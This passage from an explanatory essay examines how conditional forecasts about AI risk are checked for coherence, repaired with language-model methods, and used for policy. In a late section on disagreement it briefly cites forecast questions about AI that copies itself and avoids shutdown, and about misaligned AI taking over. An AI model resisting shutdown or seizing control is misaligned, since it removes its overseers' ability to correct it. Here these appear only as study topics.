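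The case for coherence weighting is that a contradiction proves at least one of the forecaster's numbers is wrong, and it can be found without waiting for AI outcomes that may be decades away. In language models, larger contradictions tend to accompany larger errors. But a forecaster who ignores the condition and gives A the same probability whether or not it holds is also coherent, and would gain weight over one who thought hard about the condition and made a small mistake.

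For rare outcomes, the result also depends on how the analyst measures incoherence. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, while her other answers imply 0.05%. A concerned forecaster says 25%, while his other answers imply 23%. In percentage points, the skeptic's gap is 40 times smaller, so she would get more weight. In log-odds, her gap is about six times larger, so the concerned forecaster would get more weight. The choice of scale alone could therefore raise or lower the group's estimate of AI risk a great deal.

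Coherence weighting also requires the original answers. If a survey prompts people to fix contradictions, as the Forecasting Research Institute's did, the researchers need to keep a record of the first answers to calculate the weights. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of weighting on AI forecasts.

### Adjusting a language model's forecasts with related questions

Researchers can question a language model repeatedly, so they can also repair a forecast using the model's answers to related questions. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to do this. To adjust P(A), for example, it generates a related event B and asks the model for P(B), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B). It then treats all four answers as market prices, finds the coherent prices that would give a trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new price for A as the adjusted forecast.

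If the model answers 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another wording of the same question, the system averages the two answers in log-odds and returns 55.5%. There is no such simple formula for adjusting forecasts to satisfy the law of total probability, so the system finds the adjusted probabilities numerically.

Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini on the questions generated from news articles. The table shows the Brier score after one and four rounds of adjustment. Each round of the total probability adjustment uses a new related event.

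| Questions used for the adjustment | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| The same question, reworded | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| The opposite question | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| Both reworded and opposite questions | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Law of total probability | 0.172 | 0.173 |

The researchers expected adjusting forecasts with the law of total probability to improve accuracy as well as consistency, because each related event gives the model something relevant to consider. This adjustment did produce the best score, about 7% below the original, but they concluded that the results weren't clear evidence for their hypothesis. They found no reliable improvement in accuracy across the different adjustments.

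Much of the 7% improvement may have come from averaging out noise. Rewording the question adds no new considerations, yet it lowered the Brier score by about 5%. A fairer test would compare one round of the total probability adjustment, which uses three extra answers, with the average of the original answer and three more answers to the same question.

Adjusting the model's forecasts with opposite questions cut its failure rate on the check for opposites from 43% to 9% over four rounds, but its accuracy worsened, as shown by a higher Brier score. The model also became less consistent on other checks. Its average violation of the product rule, P(B) × P(A|B) = P(A and B), more than doubled.

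Adjusting forecasts doesn't always remove even the contradiction it targets. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The system adjusts the first forecast to about 55% using the 50% and 60%, and the second to about 65% using the 60% and 70%. The two adjusted forecasts still differ by ten points because the system used different related questions for each. The same thing can happen with conditional forecasts. After one round of adjustments based on the law of total probability, the model still failed 22% of new tests of that law, down from 27%.

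Paleka and colleagues tested only a few combinations because of the cost. Using all ten of their checks takes 49 language model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. They estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Projection ignores the information in a model's explanations of its forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained a small language model to use those explanations. The original forecasts came from GPT-5.1, which could search for news published before each question's release date. The test used 1,587 ForecastBench questions, released between May and July 2026, on subjects including economics, elections and sports.

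For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as the opposite question, a list of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, or a series of increasingly broad events. A typical group had about seven questions. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately. The trained model, or reconciler, then read all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in a group and produced new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

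The table shows the changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 100% | Order of broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

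The two methods that removed every contradiction were the least accurate of the four. Projection still improved accuracy a little. The theorem didn't guarantee this improvement, because it covers the total score for a group of questions, while Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each group.

Asking a model to make its forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the questions, the original probabilities and the rules, but not its earlier reasoning, and told it not to make arbitrary changes just to satisfy the rules. Its revised forecasts satisfied all the rules but were less accurate than the originals. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 in place of the trained reconciler and showed it the reasoning, its Brier score improved by 5.8%, but it removed only 18% of the violations involving totals and 2% of those involving order.

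Yuan and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as projection. The improvement was 9.7% when they stopped rewarding consistency during training, and 8.9% when they replaced the related questions with ten runs of the same question. Neither result differed significantly from the full method's. Rewarding consistency and using related questions made the forecasts more coherent, but the reasoning accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

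Averaging ten runs may be good enough for someone who cares only about accuracy. The reconciler's Brier score was lower than that of the averaged forecasts, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Averaging also needs no training. But it removes only about half of the incoherence, as one would expect if some of the model's contradictions are stable and others change from run to run.

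None of the rules in this test involved conditional forecasts, so the 9.3% figure doesn't show how well a reconciler would repair a contradiction between P(A), P(A|B) and P(A|not-B). Researchers could instead ask for the probability of each of the four combinations of A and B, since exactly one of them must happen and the existing method already handles lists like that. They would then have to divide P(A and B) by P(B) to recover P(A|B), which magnifies errors when B is unlikely.

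Training a reconciler directly on conditional forecasts would avoid the division but take more data. If each condition has a 2% chance of being met, only about one in 50 forecasts of P(A|B) will have an outcome to learn from. Questions about AI catastrophe would supply almost no outcomes, so the reconciler would have to train on other subjects and generalize to AI.

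## How should a reader use a conditional forecast about AI?

A conditional forecast that is consistent with the forecaster's other forecasts can show what she thinks an AI outcome depends on. It is a weaker guide to what a policy would achieve, even when all her forecasts are fully consistent.

### Four checks

1. Write out each forecast with its outcome, condition, deadline and date. Continue only if they match.
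2. Apply the range test: P(A) should lie between P(A|B) and P(A|not-B).
3. Recompose P(A) using P(B), and subtract the result from the stated P(A) to get the gap. If nobody has published P(B), solve for the value that would make the other numbers fit, and ask whether the forecaster could believe it.
4. Compare the gap with the conditional difference.

The fourth check shows how far to trust the conditional difference. In the licensing law example, correcting only the forecast of an accident with the law in place reversed the law's apparent effect.

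A reader can reverse the direction in this way whenever P(A) fails the range test, as long as the corrected forecast is between 0 and 1. A gap as large as the conditional difference always means that P(A) fails, because the recomposed forecast lies between the two conditional forecasts. In that case, a reader can't determine even the direction of the difference from the numbers alone. P(A) can also fail with a smaller gap, as it does here, where the gap is 8 points and the difference is 10.

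If P(A) passes the range test, correcting one conditional forecast can change the size of the difference but not its direction. The forecaster who said 12% overall could make her forecasts consistent by lowering her estimate of the risk without the law from 20% to about 13%. The law would still appear to reduce the risk, but by about 3 points instead of 10.

### A sign that would cut the risk to 6%

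The forecasts of the illustrative concerned participant from Rosenberg and colleagues pass every check. The participant's risk of an AI catastrophe is 25% overall, 6.2% if an early sign with a 20% chance appears, and 29.7% if it doesn't. But the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to 25% only because the 29.7% follows from the other three numbers, so a reader should ask whether the participant would accept 29.7% as a forecast.

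Although the conditional difference is −23.5 points, the participant's forecast would fall by only 18.8 points if the sign appeared and rise by 4.7 points if it didn't. The rise is four times as likely as the fall but a quarter of the size, so the expected change is zero. After the deadline, the participant will probably be slightly more worried, because the sign would be good news but probably won't appear.

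The study's group figures need more care. One question was whether one of the top four AI labs would be in a non-democracy by 2030. The skeptics' median risk of catastrophe was 0.18% if so and 0.21% if not, and their median overall forecast was 0.10% at the start of the project and 0.12% at the end. These medians fail the range test because the overall forecasts are below both conditional ones, even though the calculated numbers fit for each individual. This can happen because the medians can come from different people and not every participant answered every question.

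### An 80% chance of AGI and a median year of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists. The median forecast for the year this happens, assuming it does, is 2050. The heading above these results omits that condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean a 50% chance by then.

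Let B be agreement before 2100 and A be agreement by 2050. A can't happen without B, so P(A | not B) is zero, and by the law of total probability P(A) is 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. The same calculation works for the other published dates.

| Agreement that AGI exists | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so it would get there around 2057 if the probability rises steadily. Leaving out the condition therefore makes AGI seem about seven years closer.

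The 40% is only a rough estimate because it multiplies two medians. Three invented experts show how it could go wrong:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, given AGI before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

The first two medians multiply to 40%, but the median expert puts the overall probability at 25%. If the experts who think AGI is more likely also expect it sooner, the experts rank in the same order in every column and 40% is correct. The institute could check this by multiplying each expert's own numbers and publishing the median result.

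The post also defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, an AGI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In a footnote, it must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system could meet either definition before the other.

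The date of agreement may also differ from the date of AGI, because the panel could take years to recognize AGI. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of this panel, the institute revised the post and its report after an error over a similar question about what other people would conclude.

None of these checks can correct forecasts that underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it more. The institute's survey contains a possible example. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1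 hours in May, before the survey closed.

### A conditional risk and an unconditional one in the same fraction

One group gave a 38% chance of an AI existential catastrophe if developers built AGI by 2070, and a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. A newsletter compared the two forecasts and concluded that takeover made up roughly two thirds (25/38) of the total risk.

A commenter pointed out that the 38% is conditional on AGI and the 25% isn't. The group gave transformative AI an 81% chance, so an overall takeover risk of 25% implies a 31% risk if transformative AI arrives (0.25 / 0.81). Takeover then makes up about 82% of the risk (31 / 38). The newsletter's author accepted the correction. The mistake had nearly doubled the share left for other causes, such as deliberate misuse, from 18% to 34%.

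The reader could instead multiply the 38% by 81% to get an overall risk of 31%. Dividing 25% by 31% again gives roughly 80%. Either method works because the two risks are then either both conditional on the same thing or both unconditional.

The corrected figure is still approximate because it rests on the assumptions that AI can't take over without being transformative and that "transformative AI" and "AGI by 2070" are the same condition. If AGI is more dangerous when it arrives early, the takeover risk given AGI by 2070 would be higher than 31%, and takeover's share would rise too.

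### Random errors make questions look more informative

Researchers use conditional forecasts to find out which events are most worth watching. One simple measure is how much learning whether B happened would improve the forecaster's expected Brier score:

expected improvement = P(B) × P(not-B) × (conditional difference)²

Random errors tend to inflate this measure. Suppose the forecaster's true conditional difference is d, and her two conditional forecasts contain independent errors that average zero and have standard deviations s and t. Positive and negative errors cancel in the average difference, but not in the average squared difference:

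average of (stated difference)² = d² + s² + t²

If s and t are both 5 points, an event that makes no difference will typically seem to make a difference of about 7 points.

Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score to improve from learning whether the sign appeared. This measure can't be negative either, so errors in the answers also tend to push it up. They expressed it as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The median value of participants' best questions was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics.

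These percentages are probably too high, because picking each person's highest score favors scores with large errors. When the researchers instead ranked questions by each group's median value, the best question with a 2030 deadline was worth 2.4% to the concerned group and 1.2% to the skeptics. Part of the drop from the earlier percentages is real, since people disagree about which questions matter.

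Errors can also make a question look less informative than it is. Six questions had zero value for the median person in each group, and some of those zeros may come from participants who repeated their overall forecast instead of working out a small change.

The researchers asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The table shows the concerned group's median answers, which give an idea of how unstable such answers can be.

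| | Risk if disasters | Risk if no disasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute forecast | 37% | 23.3% | +13.7 points |
| One-hour forecast | 17% | 23.4% | −6.4 points |

The second version had the same wording with a few clarifications. Some participants may have changed their minds after more thought, for example by deciding that disasters would prompt a strong response, and the medians may come from different people. But a reader who saw only the first version would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who saw only the second.

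The researchers tested how much the rankings depended on chance by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 11 participants in each group. For the concerned group, a question about whether the world economy would grow by 15% in a year before 2070 was more informative than almost every other question in all samples. For the skeptics, a question about AI regulation beat the one ranked just below it in only about half the samples, and the researchers think chance probably made it look more informative than it was.

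This method can't remove the upward bias, because every sample reuses the same answers, including their errors. Asking each person twice would help. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the product of the two stated differences averages d², with no extra term from noise.

### What regulation reveals and what it causes

The regulation question was whether, by the end of 2030, the US government would adopt at least five of 12 policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser published through Open Philanthropy. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 18% if the government did so and 27.8% if it didn't. If that difference were causal, the policies would cut the risk by about ten percentage points.

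Rosenberg and colleagues warn against that reading. They think most participants considered both what the event would cause and what it would reveal about the world in 2030. The policies might reduce the risk, but the government might adopt them only because AI had become alarming. In that case, the ten-point difference would understate their benefit.

It could also overstate the benefit, because a government that adopts five of these policies is probably taking AI risk seriously in other ways. Three of the concerned participants lowered their overall forecasts during the project because of how governments or the public were responding to AI. The published numbers don't show which of these effects is larger.

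The difference also depended on the wording. A ten-minute question about adopting at least four of the 12 policies had medians of 20% if they were adopted and 22.9% if they weren't, a difference of about three points. Requiring a fifth policy is unlikely to account for the other seven points.

A reader can get closer to cause and effect by asking for separate conditional forecasts for each kind of future. In the earlier example with fast and slow AI progress, the law seemed to raise the risk overall, but it lowered the risk when AI progress was fast and made no difference when it was slow. Alexander describes extending this to many variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a person but take an AI forecaster little effort. The method works only if the list includes the variables that matter, and Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

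FutureSearch makes a similar distinction between its products. Its guide recommends conditional forecasts for events outside the customer's control. For the customer's own choices, it recommends a separate tool that makes explicit assumptions about intervening. FutureSearch also tells customers that nearly identical forecasts for the two branches mean the condition doesn't affect the outcome. That conclusion is too strong, because the forecasts could also match if the model failed to account for the condition, or if the condition reduces the risk but tends to occur when the risk is high.

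### Should governments use these numbers?

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that the main challenge may now be working out how to use forecasts rather than making accurate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use forecasts of AI extinction risk at all. When they reposted the essay in 2026, they said the estimates had become no more rigorous.

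They argue that a probability needs a justification that a skeptic could accept. Car insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Without such support, they say, an estimate of extinction risk may be just a guess, even if it looks like a measurement.

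Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts the release of open AI models harms people who would benefit from them, and owes those people an explanation they could reasonably accept. They don't object to forecasting in general or to research on forecasts of human extinction from AI, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

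Flawed forecasts can still help people find out what they disagree about. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether METR or a similar group finds AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown would close only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant, even though this was one of the best questions they found for bringing the two sides together. This suggests that most of the dispute is about what happens after 2030, which could be true even if both sides' estimates of the risk are badly wrong.

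Participants disagreed about how 15% economic growth would affect the risk of catastrophe, and a median would have hidden that disagreement. Ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no difference. The concerned group was also split, with six expecting a lower risk and five a higher one. Researchers can investigate that disagreement without knowing the probability of extinction.

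This defense is weaker for decisions about costly policies. On the regulation question, the concerned group's median risk was 35% lower with the policies, and the skeptics' was 29% lower (0.10% instead of 0.14%). These relative reductions are similar, but the absolute reductions are 9.8 and 0.04 percentage points. A government weighing the policies against their costs needs the absolute reduction. That depends on the overall level of risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify an estimate of it.

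So their objection succeeds against a government that cites a 10% extinction risk as its reason for restricting open models. It is much weaker against one that uses conditional forecasts to decide which AI capabilities to test for, since the tests would be useful under a wide range of risk estimates. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration even argued that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. If so, the government doesn't need to know which number is right, but it still has to explain why the risk isn't far below 1%.
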